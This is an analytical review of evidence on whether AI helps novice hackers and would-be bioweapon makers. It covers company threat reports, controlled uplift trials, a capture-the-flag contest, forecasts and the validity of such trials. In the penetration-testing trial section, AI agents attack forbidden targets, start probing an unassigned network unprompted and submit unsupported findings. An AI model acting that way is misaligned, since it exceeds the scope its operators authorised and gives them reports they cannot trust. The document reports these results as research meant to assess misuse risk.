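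The hacktivist then used AI to build a search engine that combined this material with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks. They put it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. The hacktivist ran the entire month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so other people paid for the AI.

Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into the equivalent of advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for well-resourced and usually state-backed groups. The case shows how much one person could do, but it is less clear that the person was unskilled, because Anthropic doesn't assess the hacktivist's own ability, as AWS did the firewall attacker's. The hacktivist used AI to develop an attack on a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a popular system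 for running websites, and built a custom tool for finding stolen keys. A capable programmer with the same AI could have done both.

The same doubt applies to the financially motivated cases. Anthropic disrupted several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one break-in, an affiliate went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work as the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours.

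Anthropic says operators in such cases often may not understand the systems they have entered, and leave the details to the AI. This is close to saying that people can now use methods they have not mastered. But the company also calls these operators "advanced threat actors", and the collective was known for large thefts. AI may therefore have greatly sped up attackers who were not beginners.

Some press coverage treated small groups as unskilled. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible new software vulnerabilities in a month. According to Anthropic, both attended a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. They had more training than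 most people a forum would call skids.

Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can show that something has happened, but not how often. The company also reports that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, and that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a human directed at every step.

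Anthropic thinks lower costs make it profitable to attack targets that were once not worth the effort, and encourage attackers to try many targets while giving each little attention. The firewall attacker did this. Anthropic also found that several groups had used free, publicly available software that automates many stages of an attack around an AI model. In the 832-account study, Guru and colleagues had identified the software attackers build around a model as what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers, and beginners no longer need the skill to write such software once someone has published it.

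### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

The other large AI companies have published accounts of misuse, but these contain less evidence about unskilled attackers. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about. The criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims, and Google thinks that discovering it may have stopped them.

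Hughes and colleagues had seen no credible account on the forums of anyone using AI to find a new vulnerability, so the case suggests that criminals can do things with AI that never appear there. However, Google did not have the conversations in which the exploit was written, and inferred the use of AI from the code, which had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity rating. Google also described the people responsible as "prominent" cybercriminals, so the case is evidence about what established criminals can do with AI and provides little evidence about beginners.

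The headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summed up a later Google report in terms of attackers' resources, which are easily confused with skill. A good programmer with no money or staff is a lesser-resourced attacker, and AI could help that person enormously while doing nothing for someone who cannot program.

Microsoft has made the broadest claim. Its *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes AI as "making the capabilities of sophisticated actors available to everyone". Microsoft compared AI to a phishing operation in which criminals could subscribe to separate services for message templates, infrastructure, email distribution and selling the access they gained. That operation is good evidence that rented services lower the barrier to entry, which Hughes and colleagues also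 argue, but it does not show that AI has had the same effect. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, is more cautious. It says that criminal services have already lowered barriers to entry and that AI is "likely to compound this trend".

OpenAI's reports give a different impression. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) stated that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive capabilities from OpenAI's models. The eight case studies listed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern scams, influence campaigns and one operation that the company calls "virtual targeting". None is listed as a network break-in.

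OpenAI's account may differ from Anthropic's because the companies have different customers, look for misuse differently or chose different kinds of cases to publish. Anthropic's sample is largely people using a coding agent, while OpenAI's list for February is mostly people trying to deceive others. The two companies also mean different things by a gain in capability. OpenAI's statement concerns abilities that are new to attackers in general, whereas the barrier to entry depends on those new to a particular person. The firewall attacker used only well-known methods but, in AWS's assessment, could not have used them on that scale alone.

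## The case for relying on controlled trials

The main argument for relying on controlled trials is that accounts of attackers using AI, however many there are, don't show what those attackers could have done without it. More field evidence therefore would not settle whether AWS was right that the firewall attacker needed AI to run so large a campaign.

Trials also provide a better record of failure. Field evidence comes mostly from people who made some progress, but in a trial, someone who gives up at the first question counts as much as someone who finishes.

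Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, find a similar gap in the tests that AI developers run on their own models. Google, for example, asked specialists whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In red-teaming, another common test, people try to get harmful material out of a model and stop once they succeed. Neither test shows whether a search engine would have been as useful, or whether anyone could act on the answer.

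Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. They then calculate two ratios:

uplift ratio = people with AI ÷ people alone

synergy ratio = people with AI ÷ the better of people alone and AI alone

Suppose novices complete 5 per cent of a set of tasks alone and 20 per cent with AI, while the AI completes 25 per cent by itself. The uplift ratio is 4, because the novices complete four times as many tasks with AI as without it. The synergy ratio is only 0.8, because they complete fewer tasks with the AI than it completes alone.

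### The RAND trial

RAND ran its trial for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI, and the other half were in control groups without it. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all used as chatbots.

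The exercises covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack, so participants could make progress without finishing. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, even with eight hours to work on them.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more. Most of their estimates of AI's effect on completing a chain were statistically insignificant at every skill level.

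A trial of this size can give only an imprecise estimate of how much AI helps novices. If half of the participants were novices, split evenly between the AI and control groups, there would be about 39 in each. The margin of error on an 18-point gap would then be roughly 20 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to nearly 40 points. The difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because both gains are uncertain. The importance of an 18-point gain also depends on the starting success rate. A rise from 2 to 20 per cent would mean ten times as many successful novices, whereas a rise from 60 to 78 per cent would mean only 30 per cent more.

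Sample size matters less on the harder chains, because AI cannot have raised the completion rate by more than the share of AI users who finished, and that share was close to zero. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most novices to carry out a difficult attack in a day. It is weaker evidence on whether AI got them closer, since people who failed at the second step and people who failed at the last were both counted as not finishing.

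Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed, so random assignment doesn't fully protect it from bias. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, while equally weak novices in the control group would fail and be left out. The real gain in speed for novices could then be larger than 2.2 times.

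AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than making every step easier by the same amount. If so, AI could bring in more attackers outside the trial, an effect that a trial cannot measure. RAND therefore urges AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and security teams to prepare for more persistent ones.

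These results are for chatbots with their safeguards on, and half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Sperisen and colleagues later found that a coding agent could solve the same challenges.

### Smaller steps for script kiddies

A trial that counts steps can detect help that a count of completed attacks would miss. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try, and divided each into steps that experts had checked for feasibility. They first tested ten models without human participants. The models rarely refused when they received the steps one at a time, and most produced functionally complete code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote the code closest to ready for use.

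Those model tests show that anyone who asked in the right way could get the code. They don't show that a beginner could ask in the right way, because experts had already done the planning. They also don't show that a beginner could make the code work, which is where forum members said beginners got stuck.

Che and colleagues examined that last problem in a study of 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. Novices with AI-generated code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71 steps. The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

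The result was less clear when Che and colleagues calculated an effect for each task and combined the eight. They estimated that a randomly chosen novice with the code would outperform a randomly chosen novice without it 59 per cent of the time, with an interval of 46 to 72 per cent. That interval includes 50 per cent, which would mean no effect. They attribute this to having only eight tasks. The 101 attempts give reasonable evidence that the code helped on these tasks, but eight tasks are too few to show that it would help on others.

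Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. This fits the hint in the RAND trial that the least skilled gain most. However, if the ranking came from people's results without AI, some of the catching up would have happened anyway, because people who do badly once partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time.

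The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. If a novice gets one step further and then stops, the result on Che and colleagues' measure improves, but the RAND completion rate doesn't change. RAND's finding about the first questions also suggests this kind of partial progress.

### Experienced testers with an agent

The clearest benefit from AI came in a trial without novices. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack an organisation's systems with permission in order to find weaknesses. They recruited 40 people with practical experience of this work and matched them in pairs, mainly by experience. They then randomly gave one member of each pair access to AI. Matching helps in a small trial because otherwise most of the experts could land in one group by chance.

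Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice network. They received only an entry address and a list of permitted targets. The network had an outer zone open to the internet and three internal networks behind a firewall, so participants had to break into the outer zone first.

The AI group used Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of Anthropic's. Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing for safety reasons, so their results apply to an attacker who meets few refusals. The AI cost only about 5 per cent of each participant's fee of roughly $150.

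Experts checked every weakness that participants reported and scored each confirmed one from one to eight points for severity. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own, with the same model, network and time limit.

| Result | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
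| Reached an internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Tested forbidden targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI had both the higher score and more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. If AI made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 2,500 trials. But the highest score without AI was 158, compared with 135 with AI.

AI seems to have affected whether people reached the internal networks more than how far they went afterwards. Thirteen people with AI reached them, compared with three without it, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Once inside, people had findings on an average of 7.77 machines or other assets with AI and 8.00 without it, though this comparison is weak because it includes only three people without AI.

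This is strong evidence that a coding agent helped trained people on this network. It fits the 2026 forum posts in which people with existing skills seemed to benefit most. But it cannot show how much the same agent would help a beginner, because only one of the 20 participants in each group was in the lowest experience category, and 13 had sustained or extensive experience. Comparing the result with the RAND trial does not isolate the effect of agents either, because the participants, tasks and models also differed.

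### What people added to the agent

The agent's solo run provides the AI-alone comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. People with AI scored slightly lower on average than the agent by itself, for a synergy ratio of 65.95 ÷ 76, or about 0.87. The agent also looked at least as good as a human team when judged by the number and severity of its findings. But it never got past the outer zone into the internal networks, which people with AI reached 4.3 times as often as people alone.

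Yu and colleagues conclude that going deeper remained difficult without human involvement. A single agent run is weak support for that, because seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to get inside, so an agent with the same chance of success would fail 35 per cent of the time.

The recordings are more informative because they show what people did when the agent got stuck. The agent working alone kept investigating one web application, but none of its many findings there gave it access to the internal networks. One participant's agent stalled on the same application until the participant moved it to another, which did give access. Twelve of the 13 successful participants with AI got in through that second application.

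Some of the help participants gave their agents required very little knowledge. When an agent reported that it had run out of options, one participant told it to keep looking, and it found a way through. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. A beginner could also tell an agent to keep looking, perhaps without knowing whether it was worthwhile. Other help depended on experience. One participant noticed that an attack was taking longer than it should and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the fault and eventually gained full control of an internal machine.

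The agents also went beyond their instructions. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on forbidden targets, compared with eight by those without it, although four people accounted for 87 per cent of the 505. In at least one case, the agent found a new network and began testing it without being told to. Going outside the permitted targets is a serious fault in authorised testing. Criminals have no such list to follow, but an agent might still attack something they would rather leave alone.

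People also could not rely on the agents' reports without checking them. Experts rejected 25.5 per cent of the findings submitted by participants with AI, because the evidence did not support them or they did not count as separate findings. One report attached stolen credentials to the wrong machine. Participants without AI also made many mistakes, and experts rejected about 19 per cent of their findings.

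### The Hack The Box contest

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a much larger comparison without random assignment. In November 2025, it compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high, and calls the contest the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind.

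Everyone competed under the same conditions, but teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. The AI contest had its own prizes, and people entered it with agents they had set up. 0ca (2025), who placed fifth in the AI contest, reported in *Neurogrid CTF* capturing 38 of the 45 flags without solving any challenge by hand. 0ca launched the agents, monitored them, and prompted them to try something new when they stopped. Somebody who can build and run such a system is probably not comparable with a casual entrant who tries one challenge and leaves.

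Casual entrants may explain much of the gap. More than half of the human teams solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without it, which reduces the advantage from 3.2 times to 1.7 times. But if AI helped some teams solve their first challenge, this comparison misses that benefit because it excludes the human teams that solved nothing.

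Hack The Box's method of averaging also gives difficult challenges a lot of influence. For each challenge, Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate, then averaged these ratios. A challenge solved by 8 per cent of AI teams and 1 per cent of human teams would have a ratio of 8, even though nearly every team in both groups had failed it.

The AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank to 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent of teams, and lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human teams, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). These figures cannot show that AI slows beginners down, because Hack The Box ranked teams by their results in the contest, not by their skill beforehand. The lower-ranked group would include experts whose agent failed and leave out beginners whose agent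 worked well. The figures therefore need not contradict the RAND trial, in which novices who finished were faster with AI.

The contest is better evidence of what the strongest entrants could do than of how much AI contributed. The best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges and the best human team solved all 36. Every AI team failed to solve the same three challenges. To measure AI's contribution, Hack The Box would have needed to find teams willing to compete with or without AI and randomly assign them to one or the other.

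## Biology trials, which have no criminal community to check them

Researchers can check a trial of hacking skill against forum posts, banned accounts and the occasional server that an attacker leaves open, but biology offers very little evidence of this kind. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents. It records 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of them, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties. With so few plots, a rise in any one year would be hard to tell from chance, and many people could die before a trend became clear.

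AI developers therefore rely more on trials in biology than in other fields. Under most of their safety frameworks, they assess whether a model gives people without specialist training a material advantage over public sources. Anthropic has explained its focus on biological risk by arguing that AI, unlike a website, could help someone who gets stuck in an unfamiliar process and supply practical knowledge that people rarely write down.

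### Small trials in 2024 and 2025

The early trials were small, and several asked people to write plans instead of doing laboratory work. The table draws on Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks on creating a biological threat | At most mild uplift, not significant |
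| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Tasks on several kinds of weapon | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | AI group ahead, but too few people to judge |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 people per group | Planning how to acquire a weapon | Scores 2.53 times the control group's with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |

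Anthropic's planning trial probably had the most practical effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, and the AI group used a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, so one gifted planner could shift the average a long way, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for the result.

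Even so, few companies had done as much. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited Anthropic with one such trial and six other AI companies with none. OpenAI was among the six, although it had run its own trial on an earlier model in 2024.

Two RAND studies reached different conclusions from different kinds of evidence. A 2024 trial found no difference between teams with and without AI. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) used examples of models' guidance to argue that the models could already help a motivated user develop a weapon. Only the trial tested people, but its 15 teams were too few to rule out a moderate effect. Its models, from the summer of 2023, were also soon out of date.

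### Novices answering questions

Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Some problems were short questions about laboratory practice. Others required long written or programming work, and the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest.

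Accuracy was about 5 per cent among novices with only the internet and over 17 per cent among those with AI, a large gain of about three and a half times. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. At 5 per cent accuracy, a novice gets one answer right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about four right for every 19 wrong, or roughly 18 per cent accuracy.

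Ten participants, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered the questions in six of the eight sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in their ability should largely cancel out. But the result for those six sets depends on how only ten people used AI, however many questions they answered. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it.

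AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. On the exception, a long virology problem, they scored 0.53 against 0.58 for the control group. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had given every participant the most important published paper on the subject. If so, much of AI's advantage elsewhere may have come from finding the right source, and a good reading list for the control group would have narrowed the gap. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

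Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so this does not show that AI made novices as capable as experts. In many cases the AI alone scored higher than novices using it. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone and novices with AI scored 0.25, a synergy ratio of about 0.5.

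### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, reports a trial by Active Site, a research non-profit. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory would produce a virus, using a harmless one. They received safety training and a short description of each goal, but had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

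The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result of this comparison. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

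The results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI, whose users had higher success rates on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the control group. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who drops out early also fails every later step. In a statistical model that accounted for how far each person got, the probability that AI gave any benefit, however small, was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

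Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval from the computer-based study, converted to the same kind of ratio, is roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The two intervals barely overlap, which suggests that AI helped more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

### How both results can be right

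The results probably differed mainly because the two studies measured different outcomes. Participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the models do not explain the difference, although other details of the studies also varied. Someone who looked only at correct answers would conclude that AI had more than tripled what novices could do, while someone who looked only at completed laboratory work would conclude that it had added nothing, even though both studies used a control group.

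One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A novice can read how to keep a sample sterile and still contaminate it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models often had no images of what had gone wrong.

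But this explanation does not fit the results for individual tasks well. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it was easier than expected, and AI seemed to help with it most. AI was least useful for assembling pieces of DNA, where 16 per cent succeeded with AI and 18 per cent without it, even though much of that task is planning that people can do at a computer.

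Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis had counted 56 AI users as requesting the right materials for the task, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 per cent. Poor hands-on skill may therefore explain fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

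The models had often given bad advice, so better models might have helped more. The 41 per cent is probably too optimistic for novices in general, because those who chose correctly may have been more careful at the bench. These counts cover only the AI group. They help to explain why its members failed, but do not show whether the AI's advice was worse than what people found on the web.

Mak and other scientists at SecureBio have also argued that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of each group learned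 to grow cells without a teacher. But only about 6 per cent of participants completed all the core tasks in eight weeks, even with all the equipment provided.

### Trials with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The newer models also handled badly worded questions better, which matters for novices who do not know the right terms. These results are a good reason to expect more uplift in a repeat of the trial, but they come from testing models, not people.

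Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, ran a larger trial on a model that had not yet been released. The 527 participants had some basic training, and wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some used AI from the start, some worked without it, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological plans, and biology gave the least cause for concern. Amazon then added protections and retested the model. The radiological result is more credible because a company has little to gain from reporting a danger in its own model.

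The biological result is less reassuring than "no material uplift" suggests. An improvement counted only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. With rules strict enough to make false alarms rare, a real effect is easy to miss.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the result depends on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely. Technical specialists gave the biological plans written with AI an average 7 per cent chance of delivering the agent, while specialists in terrorist operations gave them 25 per cent.

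Anthropic also ran a virology trial with its 2026 models. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the company's published results, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The participants were trained biologists and the trial compared two models, so the results show that the newer model was more useful to specialists but do not measure uplift for novices.

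Anthropic no longer treats help for novices as the main uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that the company already assumes several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 focused on whether the model could replace or speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to expand its tests with human participants.

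Many tests of the newest models involve no people. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes biology tests that measure what OpenAI's model can do alone, including how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can complete.

Speed is one reason. Luca Righetti of the research organisation METR, who worked on the laboratory trial, says that AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti thinks finding people who can run such a study is a bigger obstacle than the cost. He proposes running one about every six months to check whether quicker tests are still reliable.

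### Forecasts in place of field evidence

With no offenders to observe, researchers have asked forecasters what the laboratory result means for the outside world. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the control group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the highest median forecasts, at 40 per cent for the AI group and 30 per cent for the control group.

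Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After respondents learned the result, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so they thought a fivefold gain in the laboratory would slightly more than double the risk outside it. Such outbreaks are so rare that a single year can hardly show whether 0.3 or 0.7 per cent was the better estimate.

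Their forecasts for future trials are easier to check. The median respondent expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. Active Site has said it intends to repeat the experiment.

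## Do trial participants stand in for real attackers?

Volunteers in uplift trials differ from real attackers in some ways, but a trial can still be informative if the performance gap between people with and without AI would be about the same among attackers.

Paskov and colleagues give the fullest account of why trial participants might not stand in for real attackers. Their interviews in July and August 2025 covered 16 trials, with a median of 110 participants per trial. Seven of the trials examined misuse by attackers. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the study reveals little about the trials that companies run privately. It identifies problems that practitioners worry about but doesn't measure how much each has distorted results.

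### Seven sources of error

Paskov and colleagues classify each problem by the kind of validity it threatens. They do not say whether each one makes a trial overstate or understate how much AI helps, but that is usually clear from how the problem arises.

| Problem | Validity threatened | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of an attack, or an unrealistic version of it | Construct | Either way |
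| The control group has different options from an attacker without AI | Construct | Up if it has fewer options, down if it has more |
| Participants differ from attackers | External | Either way |
| Participants have less practice with AI than attackers | Internal and external | Down |
| The model changes during the trial | Construct and internal | Up if the model improves, down if it refuses more |
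| The control group uses AI | Internal | Down |
| Participants know which group they are in | Internal and external | Up if AI users try harder, down if they trust bad advice |

Several interviewees worried about task design. One, who was working on a cybersecurity trial, doubted that its practice systems were realistic enough and asked, if they were not, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a trial has to confine people to one route to an attack, so it can miss uplift on other routes. Missing that uplift would make AI look less useful than it is. When experts grade written plans, AI can look more useful than it is, because it can make a poor plan read well. Kelly and colleagues warn that fluency alone can raise scores.

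Skill with AI is harder to judge. The interviewee from an AI company expected AI to be little help to someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. In the biology laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of general AI training before assigning them to groups. Some people in the AI group hardly used it, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) with the models. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of heavier use.

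Developers can change a model without telling the researchers. The interviewee from the cybersecurity trial had noticed the same model refusing more requests than before. If a change reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group stays fair, but the result combines the effects of two versions of the model. Hong and colleagues deliberately accepted this kind of mixing when they gave participants GPT-5 on its release in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended.

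Use of AI by the control group seems to have had little effect on that trial's result. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied and on the laboratory's network, but four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted using AI for help, none in more than a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had performed like the AI group, the measured gap between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5 per cent, for example from 20 points to 19. Others may have used AI without admitting it.

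Participants' expectations are difficult to remove from these trials. A drug trial can use a placebo to hide who is getting the drug, but people know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Those without one may give up because they feel disadvantaged. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, and the AI group became less convinced that it had. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some reassurance that disappointment did not cause the results.

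Whether this counts as an error depends on the trial's purpose. If someone attempts an attack only because they believe AI will help them complete it, that attempt is a real consequence of AI. The "onboarding" uplift that RAND observed may partly reflect this kind of confidence. A researcher measuring the quality of the model's advice would need to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the confidence.

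### Volunteers and offenders

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a guide to designing such trials, concludes that it is probably impossible to recruit a truly representative group of participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI companies' safety tests, warns that company staff, a convenient substitute, may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. They might gain less from AI because they can manage without it, or gain more because they notice its mistakes.

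Volunteers also have different motives from real attackers. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. The average participant persisted through 37 of the 39 sessions, but was paid to attend. An offender may work all night for money, revenge or reputation, or may get bored and go back to buying stolen accounts.

How much time participants have matters as much as how motivated they are. Suppose AI cuts the time a beginner needs to learn an attack from 20 hours to 10. An eight-hour trial would find no uplift, because nobody in either group would finish. A 15-hour trial would find a large effect, because only the AI users would finish. A trial lasting several months would again find no difference in completion, because everyone would finish. The RAND trial gave people eight hours, and on its harder attack chains it may have resembled the first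 case. A real attacker with months to spare might eventually succeed without AI, in which case AI would save them time rather than give them a new ability.

Offenders can also choose their targets, while trial participants have to attack what the researchers give them. The firewall attacker, for example, moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones.

A small chance of success matters much more when an attacker can keep trying other systems. Suppose a beginner with AI has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into any given system, and each attempt is independent. If 39 beginners in a trial attack one system each, there is a 68 per cent chance that none succeeds, and the researchers may conclude that beginners can't do the task even with AI. A single offender who tries 300 systems has a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one. How much of this is uplift depends on whether the offender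 could have tried 300 systems without AI.

Trials usually cut participants off from other people. The control group in the laboratory trial could read forums but not post on them, and nobody could use email or messaging apps. Many offenders without AI can ask other people for help, so this control group was at a disadvantage compared with them. The same rules also stopped AI users from swapping prompts. A trial of isolated individuals cannot measure what a group would gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can turn that information into practical ability by pooling skills and equipment.

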